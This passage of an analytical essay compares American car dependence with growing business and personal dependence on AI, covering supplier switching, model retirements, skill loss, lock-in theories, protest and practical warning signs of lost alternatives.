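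Users who wanted to keep OpenAI's models could pay OpenAI directly and connect their account, or install OpenAI's own coding extension. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) suggested that the easiest choice might be to do nothing and use another model in Cursor. A direct account would not have worked with autocomplete or background agents, so some users would have had to change how they worked.

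The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended access past the deadline and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on December 2, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Cursor is now called Grok Build.

Companies also have to switch models when suppliers retire old ones. OpenAI gave six months' notice that on December 11, 2026, it would shut down GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 for companies that build on them. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) says that most programs need only a new model name. But the recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for input text and two and a half times as much for output text, though a cheaper model may be enough for simple work. Companies that have trained their own versions of a retired model lose those versions too.

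Easy switching protects customers when one supplier raises its prices, but not when the whole industry does. Suppose a developer costs the insurer $12,000 a month in pay and benefits. Replacing AI with seven more developers would cost $84,000 a month, so hiring would be cheaper only if AI cost more than $10,500 a month for each of the eight current developers. At the company He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on its main AI tool rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. If the insurer paid about $856 per developer, the price could rise twelvefold before it had a financial reason to replace AI with developers.

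Having several suppliers may make a company more dependent on AI, because it has less reason to keep people who can do the work without it. *The AI Substitution Trap*, a blog post without data, argues that to leave a supplier, a company needs the right to end the contract, data and procedures it can move, enough money to cover the change, and people who still understand the work. Without those people, it can't judge whether a new supplier is doing the job well. That seems right for unusual or complicated work, but for routine claims, an insurer could test a new supplier on old cases whose correct outcome it already knows.

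### How many companies use AI

Most American companies are far from the last row of the insurer's table. Firms that don't use AI can't depend on it, except through their suppliers, and in late 2025 just under one in five firms told the Census Bureau that they used it. That share has probably risen since. It counts a hair salon and a bank equally, so the share of workers at firms that use AI is probably higher.

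Programming is much further along. In a 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, over 70 percent of developers said they used AI every day. Estimates of how much code AI writes vary more. Fortune (2026) reported in January that a study in *Science* found AI wrote about 29 percent of Python functions by American programmers on GitHub, and that Microsoft had put its own share at about 30 percent in April 2025. These figures are already old, and at He's company, about 90 percent of pull requests were labeled as AI-written by April 2026, although they may also contain code that a person wrote.

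In *The state of AI in 2025*, published that November by the consulting firm McKinsey, only 39 percent of survey respondents said AI had affected their company's earnings at all. About 23 percent said their company was expanding its use of AI agents in at least one part of the business.

These results are evidence against the idea that AI had become indispensable to most businesses by then, but a company can depend on a tool that doesn't raise its profits. If every insurer uses AI to process claims twice as fast, competition may pass the benefit to customers, and an insurer that went back to the old speed would lose business. Researchers could test for dependence more directly by asking companies how much of last month's work they could have done without AI, and how long it would take to hire people for the rest.

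## Where the comparison between cars and AI holds and where it fails

In April 2026 the software engineer Kyle Kingsbury, who blogs as aphyr (2026), responded to readers who thought he had overlooked how useful AI is. He compared AI to cars, writing that everyone knows cars are fast, but he was asking how they would change the shape of cities. He also pointed out that much of the United States depends on cars, although a third of Americans don't drive.

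Alan Dix, a computer scientist, also worries about people who never chose the technology. In *The Abomination of AI*, he describes how shops and services move to where drivers can reach them, so other people's choice to drive leaves those without cars worse off. He calls this "car poverty". He adds that 84 percent of the world's population has no car, but many of them live in places that were never rebuilt for driving, so the figure doesn't measure car poverty.

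In *If LLMs are cars, do we want a "car-centric" internet?*, Clémentine Fourrier compares exploring the web on one's own to walking in a suburb. She argues that it becomes harder, not just slower, as search engines give answers instead of links. Some of this loss came before AI, though. She attributes the decline of blogrolls, bloggers' lists of links to other blogs, to large platforms. Similarly, American cities had begun to spread out before the highways were built.

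*Our New Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Robbins and van Wynsberghe, 2022) applies the idea of carbon lock-in to machine learning. It argues that AI is becoming infrastructure, which people build into other technologies and rarely notice until it fails. A society that relies on AI must keep supplying sensors, servers, electricity and newly trained models. The paper's example is the Facebook outage of 2021, when many businesses in Ghana could not operate. But those businesses presumably used Facebook because their customers did, and would have needed it even without machine learning.

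Robbins and van Wynsberghe's argument about carbon has the same weakness as the argument that suburbs lock in emissions, because data centers, like electric cars, can run on clean power. They reject this defense, saying that all energy use matters in a climate emergency. They have a point as long as clean power is scarce, since a data center that uses it leaves less for everyone else.

*AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a position paper for ICML, a machine learning conference. It defines AI lock-in as reliance so heavy that people lose skills, manage less well on their own and are vulnerable when AI becomes unavailable or compromised. Kim and colleagues believe this has already begun for individuals, societies and nations. They use scenarios, which can show how a failure might spread but not how likely the failure is.

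### The argument in four steps

None of these writers sets out the whole argument, but their claims suggest one:

1. People took up cars for good reasons of their own, and this removed the alternatives to driving.
2. People are taking up AI for similar reasons, and this removes the alternatives to AI in the same way.
3. Alternatives take longer to restore than to remove.
4. So people could go on depending on AI after it has stopped being worth what it costs them.

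The claim about cars is only partly true. Buying a car was usually reasonable, and buses did lose riders as a result. But the Dutch bought cars too, and they kept good alternatives to driving. In the United States, road funding, zoning and parking rules helped remove those alternatives. Private choices alone might not have produced a place like the invented family's subdivision.

### When one person's choice removes another's

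AI is most like the car where the alternative is a service that many people share. Suppose an insurer's telephone line costs $10,000 a month for a minimum staff, plus $3 for each call. With 10,000 calls a month, the average call costs $4. The insurer then adds an AI assistant, and 9,000 callers switch to it because it answers at once. The remaining 1,000 calls cost $13 each. The insurer may shorten the line's hours, which sends more callers to the assistant, and may eventually close the line. A customer whose claim is too complicated for the assistant then has nobody to call, because most other customers chose the assistant.

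Programming differs from travel in a car-dependent city because a programmer can still write code herself when all her colleagues use AI, unless her employer's targets leave her no time for it. Kingsbury says he has never used a language model for his software. He may still lose work to AI, since some prospective clients now ask Claude to do what they might have hired him for.

Friendship depends on other people more than programming does. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that emotional support from AI is path-dependent, because a chatbot is always available and adapts to its user, which makes going back to people less appealing. If a woman takes all her worries to a chatbot, her friend may also feel less free to confide in her. The most direct evidence the paper cites is a four-week study of 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day. Those who used it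 more reported more loneliness and dependence, but lonely people may have used it more. Four weeks is also too short to show whether anyone gave up on their friends.

A business can adopt AI for good reasons and still be able to do without it. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed an expert on waste-sorting robots, who said that some customers buy one if it saves enough on labor to pay for itself within about two years. A plant that bought one could probably go back to sorting by hand within months if it had to.

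People also use AI for things they would not otherwise have done, much as new lanes lead to extra driving. In a comment on Kingsbury's post, Narayan Desai describes a computer vision project that would have taught him a lot if he had done it by hand. But he would never have found the time to do that, so AI didn't replace any practice.

### How long it takes to restore an alternative

Cars displaced the alternatives slowly. Los Angeles closed its last streetcar lines about 40 years after it stopped building new ones. Restoring an alternative can be faster where the old layout survives, as in Paris, but takes far longer where homes and jobs have to move closer together.

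With AI, the slow part of reversing dependence would be training people. Krook cites a study of employment in more than 160 countries in which skilled production workers lost their skills because their jobs disappeared. If that happened to a whole profession, the profession would need to recruit new people as well as give its former workers practice.

In a hypothetical profession, careers last 40 years and the same number of people join and retire each year. If employers hire no beginners for ten years because AI does the beginners' work, the profession shrinks by a quarter. Employers can restore the numbers over the next ten years by hiring at twice the old rate, but by then nobody has between 10 and 20 years' experience. That gap moves up through the profession for another 30 years, until the last of the missing people would have retired.

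Ten years without a single beginner is an extreme assumption, and the evidence that AI has reduced hiring at all is disputed. AI might also make training faster. The tutor that gave Turkish students hints neither lowered nor raised their exam scores. A company could use AI to document how an old program works before the last person who understands it retires.

Kingsbury's case for refusing AI depends on alternatives being slow to restore. He argues that delay gives workers and governments time to adapt, and that if he is wrong, "we can always build it later". A city could turn down an urban highway in 1960 and still build it in 1970, but it could not easily get its old neighborhoods back after building one. Waiting can also do harm, because a clinic that delays buying a working detector will miss growths in the meantime.

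Kingsbury also admits that he will probably use AI at some point. A language model could write the code to control his color-changing lights, and he could check it by hand. He asks what harm that would do. It would probably do none, and a driver in 1920 could have said the same about a trip to the shops.

### If AI stops being worth it

Even if alternatives did disappear and were slow to come back, dependence would outlast its benefits only if AI became more expensive, less reliable or less suited to the work. Most drivers still get a lot out of their cars, which doesn't by itself mean they are locked in. *We've Seen This Before*, a comparison of railways, cars and AI on the transport blog Freewheeling, says that people have put up with the harm from cars because they are "just too useful".

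Schön and colleagues use a stricter definition of lock-in than most, in which an earlier choice effectively rules out the alternatives. By that definition, hardly any company is locked in to AI yet.

Access to AI can also disappear suddenly, which rarely happens with roads. A provider can withdraw a model overnight, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and people who depend on it might have to stop working. People who depend on cars, by contrast, keep driving when conditions change. Kim and colleagues include both sudden loss of access and difficulty giving up AI in AI lock-in, but the remedies differ. A company can prepare for an outage with a second supplier or enough people to cover urgent work for a few days, but to give up AI for good it needs enough people to do all of its work.

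### Comparing the features

| Feature | Cars | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime of the physical base | Streets last for centuries, houses for decades | Data centers can last for decades, chips for several years |
| Legal requirements | Many cities require parking and restrict shops and apartments | No general duty to provide AI |
| Changing supplier | Easy, since any make of car fits the road | Often easy for models, harder for software with AI built in |
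| Skills | Children get less practice at traveling alone | Some people learn less, but evidence of lasting loss is mixed |
| Expectations | Employers and clinics assume that people can drive | Some employers expect output that is only possible with AI |
| Who bears the cost | Drivers, and people who can't reach things without a car | Paying users, and perhaps beginners whom nobody hires |
| Speed of adoption | Decades | A few years |

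Streets are the best reason to expect car dependence to last, and AI has nothing quite like them. A team can often rewrite software or change a workflow in weeks, and even a shared technical standard can change quickly if everyone agrees. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives railway gauges as an example of lock-in. But in 1886, railroads across the American South moved thousands of miles of track to a nearly standard gauge in about two days, which nobody could do with a region's homes and jobs.

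But a company that has reorganized around AI would need more than a few weeks to switch. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) argues that widely used AI coding platforms give companies a reason to adapt their working methods and staff skills to them. Those methods and skills may then be harder to replace than the code.

AI dependence can also become physical. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) warns that engineers may build industrial control systems that people have no way to operate, and self-driving cars without steering wheels. A factory built like that would need AI until someone rebuilt its controls. An expert interviewed by Schön and colleagues said that data center operators have begun asking for direct gas connections. These connections could tie the data centers to fossil fuel for many years.

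No law requires businesses to provide AI the way Omaha requires builders to provide a parking space for each new home. The European Union's AI Act will instead require human oversight of high-risk systems. Builders must meet parking minimums even if their tenants don't own cars, but a company can still choose to do without AI and accept the consequences.

Professional standards might create the nearest equivalent to a parking minimum. If courts began to find doctors negligent for working without an AI detector, hospitals would have to buy one even if it didn't help their own doctors.

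AI may weaken some older kinds of lock-in to suppliers. According to *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026), companies that use AI to write their own software keep the code and can change AI providers fairly cheaply. An insurer stuck with a vendor's claims system might now be able to replace it. But companies that buy software with AI built in may find it harder to leave, because the assistant works only with that vendor's product.

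AI could harm people's skills more than cars do because it does so many kinds of work. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) contrasts calculators, which are highly reliable and replace one well-defined skill, with language models, which people use for reasoning, writing and judgment. The models were not reliably correct in any of these when the paper appeared. They have improved since, but people still need judgment to notice when the models are wrong.

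Fortune's *From freedom to constraint how cars boxed in American life* (2025) puts American car debt at $1.6 trillion, owed by more than 100 million people, an average of at most $16,000 each. Most people who use AI, by contrast, pay by the month and owe nothing if they stop. Data center owners carry more of the risk, so they have a reason to keep demand high, as carmakers do when their plants are half idle.

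Both cars and AI can also burden people who don't use them. Freewheeling reports that 95 percent of British owner-occupiers have a car but a third of renters do not, so the losses from car-centered planning fall largely on people with less money. Kingsbury says his electric company raised its rates and blamed data centers.

The fast adoption of AI leaves less time to notice harm and agree on rules. But it also means that most people now at work learned their jobs without AI and could still teach others to do the same. That advantage will shrink as they retire.

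### Protest for and against

The argument from car dependence to AI dependence includes only steps that make people more dependent, and leaves out how they might resist. Jedlička raises this objection to theories of "gradual disempowerment", including the one in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025). Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and government until the loss was effectively irreversible. Jedlička replies that people notice such changes and organize against them. His examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. He also expects countries with different institutions to diverge.

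Hila makes a similar point about individuals, who may rely on a model for a long time and then change their habits after catching it in repeated errors.

Jedlička treats lock-in as one mechanism among several, and he concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

The history of cars partly supports him. Dutch street protests helped change national policy, and the Netherlands ended up much less dependent on cars than the United States. But people who depend on cars also protest to protect driving, as many French drivers did in 2018. Jedlička imagines workers and companies that depend on AI similarly forming a political bloc to defend it against the people it has displaced. Protest is therefore more likely to preserve alternatives if it comes before most voters depend on AI.

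### Signs that alternatives are disappearing

The number of people using AI would be a poor warning sign of dependence on it, just as car ownership is a poor measure of car dependence. A better sign is the options that remain for people who don't use AI. For the insurer's customers, that means how many hours a day a person answers the phone, how long callers wait and whether they pay extra.

The simplest way for a company to check its dependence on AI is to do some ordinary work without it a few times a year. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, recommends that organizations periodically reassess how they rely on AI. If the insurer's team finished ten changes on a day without AI last year but only six this year, it should find out whether people have left or lost practice. It should also count the beginners it is training, because a team of experienced developers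 could do well on this test until they retire.

Purchases can give an earlier warning of dependence than tests of staff skill. A factory that orders machines without manual controls has given up manual operation for as long as it keeps those machines, even if its staff could still run the old ones.

The loss of an alternative to AI is serious if people would need that alternative when AI fails, or if they have good reason to prefer it. Some lost alternatives don't matter. Few shops sell sextants, for example, but most people don't miss them.

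New rules that require the use of AI deserve the most attention because, like parking minimums on a smaller scale, they bind people who would have chosen otherwise. For example, a public office might accept applications only through an AI assistant, or an insurer might refuse to cover hospitals that don't use AI detection tools.
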